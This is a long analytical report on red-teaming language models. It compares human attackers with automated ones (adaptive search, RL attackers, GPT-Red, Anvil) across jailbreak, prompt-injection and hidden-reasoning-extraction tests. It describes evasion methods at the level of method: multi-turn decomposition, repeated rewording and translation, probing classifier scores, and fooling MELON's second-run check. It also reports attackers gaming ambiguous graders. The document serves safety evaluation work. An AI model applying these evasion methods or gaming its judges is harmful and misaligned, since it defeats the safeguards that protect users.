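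Li and colleagues found that 91.62% of successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn. If the other 8.38% were spread evenly over the defences, people succeeded with a single message on about 4% of requests against RR, 6% against LAT and 7% against DERTA. The combined automated scores against the same defences were 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%. On this rough estimate, people's entire lead over the automated attacks came from attacks that took several messages.

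Nobody tested whether people would have lost if they had been limited to one message. Someone who can send any number of messages has little reason to make the first as strong as possible. Li and colleagues suggest imposing a one-message limit in future work.

A successful attack can also take several turns for different reasons. One of the seven tactics Li and colleagues list, a series of questions that seem harmless one at a time but add up to a harmful request, only works as a conversation. Direct requests and obfuscation also worked against all four defences, and neither needs a conversation in principle. With those tactics, the extra turns may often have been retries after a refusal. Red-teamers reported that they could get DERTA to help again after it had refused, but a single gibberish reply from RR spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to go back or start again.

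People also adapted to each defence, while the automated attacks kept their default settings. One red-teamer had relied on a trick against CYGNET, found that it almost never worked against LAT, and found another that did. A different red-teamer attacked CYGNET with fake scholarly articles, written by a chatbot, that made harmful ideas seem respectable, so the human attacks had some automated help.

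Later tests suggest that human attackers succeeded partly because they used several turns. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. *MultiBreak* (2026) also finds that conversations expose more failures, though such gains may simply come from a larger search budget (*MT-JailBench*, 2026). However, in *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed Li and colleagues' human conversations into single messages that did as well or better on other models, when they counted the best of three versions.

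Li and colleagues say their study is not a one-to-one comparison and does not show that human red-teaming is superior. People cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. Li and colleagues also left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several turns, because its code was not yet public. Their results do show that a defence can score well against single-message automated attacks and still fail often in the kind of multi-turn conversation that chatbot users have every day.

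### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

Nasr and colleagues addressed the weakness of the automated side. Many developers had tested their defences with a fixed set of known attacks, or with a general attack that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and did not try to keep computing costs low. The twelve defences are of four kinds:

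- Prompting defences add instructions to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that an optimiser has tuned to prevent harmful replies.
- Training defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks. They are Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters are safety classifiers. They are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
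- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. They are Data Sentinel and MELON.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They used the RL attacker on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, and the LLM-guided search on the other eight. They used the gradient attack only on RPO.

The RL attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. The test of Data Sentinel measured accuracy instead, because the attacker's goal was to make the model do a different task from the one it had been given. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

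The search ran on AgentDojo, a test suite in which an AI agent uses tools such as email, a calendar and Slack. The attacks are indirect prompt injections, which try to make the agent take an action the user did not ask for. The researchers used 80 AgentDojo scenarios and allowed up to 800 queries to the target in each. For two of the models they tested, the table compares the search with a fixed attack included in AgentDojo.

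| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
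| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, so it doesn't fit into this table. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attack, but the search reached 96%.

The GPT-5 Mini columns show most clearly how a fixed attack can mislead, because the attack never worked on this model, even with no defence. A developer who tested any of these defences on it with only the fixed attack would have measured a perfect score and learned nothing about the defence. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model and in at least 47% with each defence.

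Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates above 90% for most defences, but attacks did not reach that rate against any defence on GPT-5 Mini. They believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, for example by running several searches in parallel, but they did not test this.

Automated attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacking model knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON attributes the instructions to the tool output rather than the user. Without a description of MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run. Once the attacking model had a full description, it quickly learned to write attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success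 rate rose to 95%.

The researchers picked one promising method for most defences, so their results do not rank the methods. RPO is the only defence for which they report two automated attacks, and the gradient attack did almost as well as the RL attacker (96% against 98%). Their low opinion of gradient attacks comes more from earlier experience than from this test. They describe such attacks as slow, resource-intensive and hard to tune, and note that Data Sentinel's developers had reported almost no missed attacks when they tested it with GCG. GCG also performed poorly in Li and colleagues' tests, where it succeeded on only 2.9% of requests against both RR and LAT, despite its white-box access.

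Gradient methods have a much better record with image classifiers, where Nasr and colleagues say that simple versions that need little computation break defences far more effectively than any person could. Derivatives describe the effects of tiny changes, which are possible in images but not in text, where a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. GCG's focus on a compliant opening may be another weakness, because red-teamers found that RR could collapse into gibberish later in the reply even after they had tricked the model at first.

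Both studies tested Circuit Breakers, the method behind the defence that Li and colleagues call RR. In 2024, six automated attacks together broke it on 8.3% of HarmBench requests, and people broke it on 51.7%. A year later, Nasr and colleagues' RL attacker broke it on 100%. The tests differed in that the RL attacker could use token probabilities, had a description of how the defence worked, and made 160 attempts on each test case. The two teams may also have used different parts of HarmBench. Still, the RL attacker seems to have succeeded by submitting one candidate text at a time, without building up a conversation. Much of the human lead in 2024 was probably due to weak automated attackers rather than a general limit on what programs can do.

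### A crowd against a single program

Nasr and colleagues tested human attackers in an online competition with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. It used AgentDojo scenarios with ten models and five defences. Each scenario appeared once with a defence and once without. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be present. The automated search, by contrast, received the filter's confidence score after each attempt on a filtered model.

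The competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The best participant used as few as 50 queries, compared with the 800 allowed to the search.

This compares a crowd's best result with one run of a program. Adding people to a crowd raises the chance of at least one success, as does running a program more times. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of solving a scenario, the chance that at least one of them does is 99.4%. By the same arithmetic, a program that succeeds 69% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in three independent runs. The 97% figure is too optimistic, because the scenarios differ in difficulty and the program may have had almost no chance on some of them. But Nasr and colleagues ran the program only once per scenario, and they expect that several independent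 runs would help considerably because its results vary so much.

The number of queries has the same problem. The human budget seems to apply to each participant, so 100 people with 50 queries each could send 5,000 in total, over six times the search's limit. The crowd may still have been more efficient, but the published comparison can't establish that.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing the best of many attempts with a single attempt is like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one in a medical trial. Both figures can be accurate, but the difference between them does not show which treatment is better.

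Using the average participant instead would create the opposite problem. Nasr and colleagues point out that most submissions may come from people who are inexperienced or who send the same thing repeatedly. The success rate per submission was very low for some challenges. With GPT-5 and the Protect AI filter, it was 0.0%, although the researchers say that competitors beat every challenge. The likely explanation is rounding or the competition's stricter rule, which required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's. The same competition can therefore produce a human success rate of 100% if one counts challenges beaten, or roughly zero on some challenges if one counts successful submissions.

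The share of submissions that succeed is also hard to interpret as a measure of a defence. In one Slack scenario, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence and 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but participants could also have reused attacks that had already worked without it, or submitted shorter and shorter versions of one successful attack to earn more points.

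Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search, which succeeded on 69%. The gap between 75% and 69% is about two scenarios, which could easily be chance. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. On this evidence, the search was about as good as a committed individual, and both did much worse than a crowd.

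The crowd's result is still useful because, on about nine of the 29 scenarios, someone found an attack that worked after the search had failed. A developer who relied on one run of the search would have missed those weaknesses. The result is less informative about whether people find different kinds of failure, because the organisers had already fixed the action that each attack had to cause, just as HarmBench had fixed the requests in the earlier study. Neither the crowd nor the search could get credit for any other kind of failure.

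The results only partly support the prediction that people do better when attempts are scarce and programs catch up later. Some people succeeded quickly, but the automated search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. When it succeeded, its first success came after a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Later attempts build on earlier ones, so a search that starts in an unpromising direction may stay there, whereas a crowd starts in hundreds of places at once. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a search with more parallel starts would make better use of the extra queries.

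They explicitly limit their conclusion that people are often the more successful attackers to the time of writing. It applies to the automated attackers they had, run once per scenario, and doesn't extend to stronger ones such as GPT-Red and Anvil. The finding about fixed attack sets is more secure because it doesn't depend on whether people or programs are better attackers. A single adaptive attacker, human or automated, is enough to show that a defence's near-zero score was misleading.

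## Experiments with AI agents built or trained to attack

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported automated attackers that beat people by wide margins, the opposite of what the 2024 and 2025 comparisons had found. OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July, and Anthropic announced Anvil in November. Both agents try an attack, study how the target behaves, and decide what to try next. OpenAI trained GPT-Red for this work by reinforcement learning, whereas Anvil relies on the general abilities of Claude models and the tools Anthropic gave them.

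### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red mostly carries out prompt injections. In a typical task, a defender model is working for a user, perhaps searching the web or editing code, and GPT-Red may change one thing that the defender will read, such as a single search result. Its goal might be to make the defender send private data to an outsider. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing with each other. The attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and training repeated these steps:

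1. The training program picks a task and a defender from a group of models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker must achieve, and gives the attacker some information about the task, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker tests attacks on the defender, up to a limit, and submits one. The tests do not count towards the result.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
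5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must also finish the task, because otherwise it could win every round by ignoring everything it read. The validity check similarly limits the attacker. An attacker that could rewrite the user's own instructions would succeed easily, but real outsiders can't do that. OpenAI uses ordinary code and language models to enforce rules about an attack's position, length and format. When the task is a jailbreak, OpenAI also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the reply.

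The checks do not stop every shortcut. One attacker in OpenAI's experiments faced a model instructed never to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, whose characters the automatic grader would count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases, as one would expect of programs that optimise against a judge.

For the tests in step 3, GPT-Red writes its attack in a file and sends it to a tool called defender_model, which runs the defender and returns a record of what the defender did. The tool can also return ratings from judge models and the probability the defender gave each token. GPT-Red can then edit the file or write code that produces many variants. In one example, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and testing which group contained the right one.

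The researchers gave one attacking model, with no extra training, the same number of queries in two arrangements. In one, every attempt was independent. In the other, the model saw the results of its earlier attempts before it wrote the next. It succeeded more often when it could see those results, especially when it had many queries. People have always been able to learn from earlier attempts, unlike a program that just samples many attacks, and a capable language model can now do so too.

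### Why several defenders reduce mode collapse

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often fell into mode collapse, since repeating the best attack earns the highest average reward. Adding defenders changes the calculation. Let r₁(x) be the success rate of attack x against defender 1, r₂(x) its success rate against defender 2, and so on, and suppose that each of N defenders appears equally often. An attacker that always uses the same attack earns, at most, the largest value that any single x gives to

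[r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + r_N(x)] / N.

An attacker that works out which defender it is facing can choose a different x for each, and earns

[max r₁ + max r₂ + … + max r_N] / N,

where max r₁ is the success rate of the best attack on defender 1. This is never lower, and it is higher whenever no single attack is best against every defender. Suppose there are three defenders, and each gives way to a different attack 90% of the time and to the other two attacks 20% of the time. An attacker that repeats one attack succeeds 43% of the time on average, while one that matches the attack to the defender succeeds 90% of the time. The query tool makes that matching possible.

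This gives the attacker a reason to know several attacks, but not to use more than one against the same defender. Training the defenders too gives it a reason to vary its attacks on each one, because it gets less reward for an attack once a defender has learned to resist it. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate against a defender dip repeatedly during training, as the defender learned to resist one strategy and the attacker switched to another. When they trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more likely to collapse.

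They also trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many did not work on the other defenders, so the attacker had found different weaknesses in different models. There is less evidence that GPT-Red varies its attacks against a single model. Wallace and colleagues say it does, but they base this on reading the attacks rather than on a measure of diversity like the one Beutel and colleagues used.

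OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models, so few outside groups could repeat the run. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

### GPT-Red against human competitors

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025. The test ran on OpenAI's internal copy of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). The scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training.

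It is not entirely clear what the 13% measures. OpenAI's announcement presents it as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. If it is the average success rate of individual human attacks, it does not show how many scenarios people could break as a group, and those two figures were far apart in Nasr and colleagues' competition. The way OpenAI counted matters a great deal, because an attacker with a 13% chance of success on each of 13 independent attempts would succeed at least once 84% of the time. A real crowd would probably need more attempts to reach that rate, since scenarios differ in difficulty.

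The two sides also do not seem to have had the same access or the same number of attempts. GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and submit only the one it preferred, and its tool can return token probabilities and judges' ratings that ordinary users don't see. OpenAI's description of the comparison doesn't indicate that the number of attempts was matched.

GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model from which GPT-Red started, had no special training as an attacker. It roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the defender. With the query tool it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. So part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from practising on the target, and part comes from its training.

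Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that their result does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison could not test this because the competition had fixed the scenarios and goals in advance. GPT-Red has also had less training on multi-turn attacks, where people had their largest lead in 2024.

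Two further tests used less familiar targets, but neither compared GPT-Red with people. In the first, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, with a description of the system to work from, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. In the second, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red's extra training therefore seems to matter most when the obvious attacks fail.

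GPT-Red is much less successful against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In a rerun of the competition scenarios, its success rate fell below 4%. This is a real improvement, but GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both the training and the test. If GPT-Red never tries some kind of attack, GPT-5.6 may not have learned to resist it, and the test would not reveal the gap. The competition's human attacks also failed against GPT-5.6, though people had not written them for that model.

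### How Anvil works

Anthropic built Anvil because attackers can spend months trying to get past a model's safeguards, while the company has only hours or days to test them before release. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) summarises Anthropic's technical post on the system. Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions, which attack a target model and its safety classifiers in parallel. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or writing it in another language. Each session then revises its approach based on how the target responds.

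Anvil is an LLM attacker run as an agent. It doesn't need self-play, so Anthropic can improve it by replacing its Claude model. People still supply the starting strategies, and Anthropic chose the targets and defined success.

The tests covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and leaks of hidden reasoning. Each compared Anvil with people in a different way.

### More severe jailbreaks than a bug bounty

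The biology test grew out of a public commitment that Anthropic made in February 2026, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company aimed to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks of the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic would judge whether it had succeeded by writing a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty.

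In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met the goal. It had compared an automated system with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system found a better jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties lasted weeks to months. 智东西 reports the same result for Anvil and explains that jailbreaks were ranked by severity, which makes the result more informative than an attack success rate.

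In one of the biology bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, with weaker ones for three others. That is roughly the work of one and a half full-time employees over that period. Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many sessions may have been running at once. A developer can get results much sooner with Anvil, but these figures don't measure how much work or money each approach needed.

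智东西 also reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests. This comparison is fairer because extra attempts can't explain the difference, but it leaves out the cost of each request and the computation Claude uses to plan the next one.

Another possible problem is that people and Anvil had different goals. In the terms of its ongoing bounty, Anthropic asks for universal jailbreaks. If the bounties in this comparison had the same aim, participants had a reason to prefer a template that worked on more questions, even if it produced a weaker answer on one of them. Anvil could search for the most severe jailbreak on each question separately.

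Anthropic partly addressed this by also comparing universal jailbreaks. It compared the two best candidate templates that people submitted in the latest bounty with three that Anvil found. Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case. Five templates are a small sample, but the result makes it less likely that Anvil did better only because it could specialise.

The 24 pairs are also weaker evidence than 24 independent contests, because they involve eight questions about one subject and successive versions of the same type of classifier. An attack that works on one version may well work on the next. Still, 23 wins and a tie would be surprising if Anvil were no better than the bounty participants at these questions.

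### Which cyber successes count

In the cyber tests, the target had to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers. One benchmark requires a model to exploit old flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Anthropic also invited outside experts to attempt six tasks on four versions of its models, again making 24 pairs. The experts tried 22 pairs and reported success on 11. Anvil succeeded on all 24, and its first success on each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

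Anthropic then read the records of the experts' attacks and discounted nine of their 11 successes. In those nine, the experts had used a second model with weaker or no safeguards to write or run some of the attack code, but Anthropic counted an attack as a success only if the guarded target completed every step itself.

| | Outside experts | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs attempted | 22 | 24 |
| Successes with helper models allowed | 11 (50%) | At least 24 (100%) |
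| Successes by Anthropic's definition | 2 (9%) | 24 (100%) |

Anvil's success rate is twice the experts' under the looser rule and 11 times theirs under the stricter one. The two remaining successes probably understate what the experts could have done by Anthropic's definition, because once they believed they had broken a pair with a helper, they had little reason to go back and break it without one.

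The strict rule makes sense if Anthropic wants to know whether its safeguards can stop a model from carrying out a whole attack. But it excludes splitting the work between models, which a real attacker would do. Attackers can give the easy or most suspicious parts to an unguarded model and ask the guarded one only for the parts that the other can't manage. Those requests may look harmless on their own, so a classifier that examines a single conversation could miss them.

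Counting all nine cases as failures of the safeguards could be wrong too, because the helper might have managed the whole attack alone. What matters for safety is how much the guarded model adds:

added risk = P(success with helper and guarded model) − P(success with helper alone).

If the helpers could have finished the tasks on their own, this difference is close to zero and Anthropic was right to discount the cases. Otherwise, the guarded model supplied something essential, and the experts had found a failure that the strict rule excludes. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the helpers on the same tasks without the guarded model.

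Anvil itself combines two models. Its attacking model plans the work, apparently with its own safeguards off, since turning them on blocks most sessions. This does not break the rule, because the target still has to carry out the steps. But planning an attack for the target differs little from helping with it, and a person using an assistant without safeguards would naturally have it do both.

Anvil used two ordinary methods in these tests. It either split a task into parts that looked harmless, much as the experts did with their helpers, or kept rewording and translating one request until it got past the classifier. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five consecutive rewording or translation attempts. A person can do this too, but few would want to do it for hours. On the hardest benchmark, Anvil sent an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

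Anvil also had better information than many outside attackers would. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's previous automated attacker lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores, which implies that Anvil has them. Such scores, like the critic's ratings in Nasr and colleagues' search, let an attacker distinguish an attempt that almost worked from one that had no chance.

The safeguards slowed Anvil down. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. An attack success rate of 100% does not measure this slowdown. The extra messages would cost a real attacker money and give the developer more chances to notice and close the account.

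### 435 requests against 102,200

In the third test, attackers tried to make guarded models reveal the reasoning they write before answering, which developers may hide from users. The models were working on problems in mathematics, science and programming. Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests. Human experts needed more than 27 hours and about 102,200 requests, roughly 235 times as many as Anvil. 智东西 put that ratio in its headline.

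That ratio is based on only one leak for each side. If leaks occur at random at a constant rate, the wait for the first one varies about as much as its average length, so luck could have made either side look much faster or slower than it was. Under that assumption, the ratio of the two waits, each divided by its own average, lies between 1/39 and 39 in 95% of cases, so a measured ratio of 235 gives a range from about 6 to about 9,000. This range is only a rough guide, because both sides learn as they go and so don't attack at a constant rate. Anvil was very probably faster, but 235 is not a reliable estimate of how much faster.

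The later results are better evidence. By the time Anvil had sent about 102,200 requests, it had succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 problems, while the experts had just had their first success. Anvil was faster and succeeded on more problems in this test, but its worst leak was only about as severe as the experts' worst, in contrast to the biology result.

The experts must have used scripts, since sending 102,200 requests in about 27 hours means sending roughly one every second, and they sent about 2.04 million over the whole exercise. The comparison is therefore between experts with scripts and an agent that can also decide what to send. Requests from a script may be nearly identical, whereas Claude can think for a long time between requests. Counting requests thus favours Anvil, and a comparison by cost could give a smaller gap.

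Anthropic used Anvil's findings to improve the classifiers. To measure the effect, it counted the requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. Between an early version of the classifiers and the current one, this number rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Claude Fable 5.1.

There is also some evidence from real traffic, where the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other changes during the same period and does not attribute the whole drop to Anvil. But the safeguards improved against real attackers as well as against Anvil, which suggests that Anvil found weaknesses that people use.

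### Why automated attackers improved

Much of both systems' strength comes from the models they are built on. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally breaks more targets when Anthropic gives it a more capable Claude model. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, which could already match the human average with a single untested attack.

Alexander Panfilov and colleagues had described this pattern in their 2025 paper *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable models were better attackers, but that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They concluded that the capability gap between attacker and target can predict how often attacks succeed, and that human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, may become ineffective against future models.

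This helps explain why the results changed so quickly. The automated attackers in Li and colleagues' study used much weaker models than those of 2026, while the human attackers had no comparable disadvantage. It is also a reason for caution about GPT-Red's 84%. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 but attacked GPT-5.1, an older model, so the capability gap was probably in its favour. A developer testing its newest model before release has no stronger model to attack it with.

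People's abilities may be less fixed than the argument assumes, because people can use AI too. The cyber experts had models to help them write code, and the experts in the reasoning test evidently used scripts. These attackers will improve as models do. The argument applies best to people who work by hand, and it is less clear how it applies to a skilled person with a strong model.

Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from giving models better ways to search, not just from more capable models. With a similar attack budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated attacker completed 75. The previous system could return to an earlier point in a conversation, but it had no tools for probing classifier scores or exploring complex strategies. OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 also show a large improvement when the same model can query its target. Other developers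 could copy these search methods without training a new model.

### Outside checks and attackers that refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic each built the attacker, chose the target and decided what counted as success. Both want to show that their testing works. Anthropic was also judging whether it had met its own goal, though it had published the goal and the test months before the result. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) pointed out in October that nobody had presented independent validation of the biology comparison.

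Outside researchers have attacked the same companies' models, but those attacks don't verify these results. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an open-source toolkit to run four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests. Work like this can measure how often automated attacks succeed. To check whether Anvil or GPT-Red is better than people, an outside group would need access to the attacker and a human team working under the same conditions.

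Strong attackers are hard to get because the best models refuse to act as one. When Anthropic turned on the safeguards of the model that Anvil uses to attack, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, 85% of them at the first request. A developer can avoid this problem by using a version of the model without these safeguards. Several of OpenAI's experiments used an internal "helpful-only" model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the company does not give the public access to GPT-Red.

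An outsider with an ordinary account has neither option. The restrictions can also affect defensive research. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) describe an experiment inspired by Anvil, in which an AI agent repaired another model's safety training. They left biological and medical questions out of their tests to avoid triggering safeguards.

Refusing 97% of sessions also makes it harder for criminals to copy Anvil, but not impossible. If each session independently has a 3% chance of getting through, someone who starts 100 sessions has a 95% chance that at least one will run, although it may not break the target. An attacker can also switch to an open model and remove its safeguards. Such a model will usually be less capable than the best closed models, and Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that it should therefore succeed less often against them.

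## Records from competitions and testing platforms

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided who attacked which model and by what method. Practice platforms and public competitions produce much larger records, but their users choose what to attack, how, and when to give up. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free platform for practising attacks on AI systems. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who typed every attempt.

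### Typed and scripted attacks on Crucible

Each Crucible challenge gives the user a chatbot or agent and a goal, such as getting it to reveal a secret in its instructions. The study covers 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Most ran on models that are weak by today's standards, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral.

Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send requests, and Crucible supplied sample code for writing one. "Automated" therefore usually means that a person wrote a script, which is very different from using a trained attacker like GPT-Red. The study compares people who used scripts with people who did not.

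Crucible did not ask users whether they had used a script, so the researchers had to infer it. They split each user's requests into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes, and classified the sessions in three steps:

1. Simple rules settled the obvious cases. A session counted as automated if it had over 1,000 requests, or over 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer.
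2. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and on 159 sessions that they had reviewed themselves. It relied most on the number of requests, followed by the variety of IP addresses and the regularity of the timing.
3. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the sessions that the classifier thought might be automated, and a session counted as automated if either model said so.

The two models often disagreed. Claude identified 580 sessions as automated, and GPT-4o identified 881. The final total was 868 out of 19,823, although counting every session that either model identified should have given at least 881. Mulla and colleagues say they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

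The success rate is the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user solved the challenge. Of the 6,627 pairs, 347 (5.2%) involved automation. The success rate was 76.9% for the 160 pairs in which the user used only automation, and 63.1% for the 187 in which the user also had manual sessions.

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but on most of them fewer than 20 people used it. The last column below is approximate because the study gives rounded percentages.

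| Challenge | Goal | Manual success | Automated success | Users who automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whatistheflag | Extract a secret from the instructions | 71% | 100% | 20 |
| puppeteer3 | Make the model write a set phrase | 52% | 72% | 34 |
| turtle | Make an agent run forbidden commands | 8% | 75% | 4 |
| popcorn | Read a hidden database table | 0% | 50% | 22 |
| brig1 | Extract data through an agent's tools | 4% | 6% | 16 |
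| extractor | Extract protected information | 33% | 27% | 17 |
| librarian | Read protected database contents | 41% | 25% | 4 |

Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation does best on challenges that need systematic exploration or pattern matching, while manual work sometimes does better where creative reasoning matters. In their first example, a session they classed as automated solved the challenge popcorn in 614 requests by trying many small variations on a database query. In their second, someone typing by hand solved the challenge whatistheflag in 12 requests by turning the demand for the secret into a guessing game.

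The results by challenge do not support this division very well. Popcorn and librarian are both database challenges, but automation did better on one and worse on the other. Whatistheflag is the example of human creativity, yet every user who automated it succeeded. The five challenges where manual users had the higher success rate don't share an obvious need for creativity. Some of them had only two to four automated users, so chance could easily explain the difference.

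The figures for time are harder to interpret. The median solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues describe manual solving as 5.2 times faster, but those medians give a ratio of nearly eight. They also report that manual users were faster on systematic exploration challenges, which are supposed to suit automation. For the popcorn challenge, they give a typical manual time of 167 minutes, although their table shows that nobody solved it by hand.

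Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that even accurate times would favour manual work, because someone who solves a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a script. The recorded time also starts at the first request, so it excludes any earlier work on a script.

### How selection could produce the gap

Users chose whether to automate, so the gap of 22 percentage points may reflect differences between users rather than any benefit from scripts. Suppose that experienced people solve a challenge 75% of the time and casual visitors 45% of the time, with or without a script. If experienced people are much more likely to write scripts, people with scripts will have a higher success rate even though the scripts made no difference.

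| Invented users | Used a script | Solved it | Typed by hand | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 experienced | 80 | 60 (75%) | 120 | 90 (75%) |
| 1,800 casual | 20 | 9 (45%) | 1,780 | 801 (45%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 69 (69%) | 1,900 | 891 (47%) |

The totals are almost the same as Crucible's, even though the scripts had no effect. Most people who used a script were experienced, and most who typed by hand were not.

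The median Crucible user made 18 attempts in total, while the most active made 37,698, and 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. In the United States, 25% of sessions ended in a solution, compared with 13% in Singapore. Some of that difference may come from which challenges people in each country attempted.

The published figures make two other explanations unlikely. One is that people who automated picked easier challenges. If manual users had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, their success rate would still have been about 48%. The other is that people solved a challenge by hand and then wrote a script for it, which would count as an automated success. Moving all 187 mixed pairs to the manual side raises the manual success rate only to 48% and leaves the purely automated rate at 76.9%. A session classified as automated could still contain a solution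 typed by hand.

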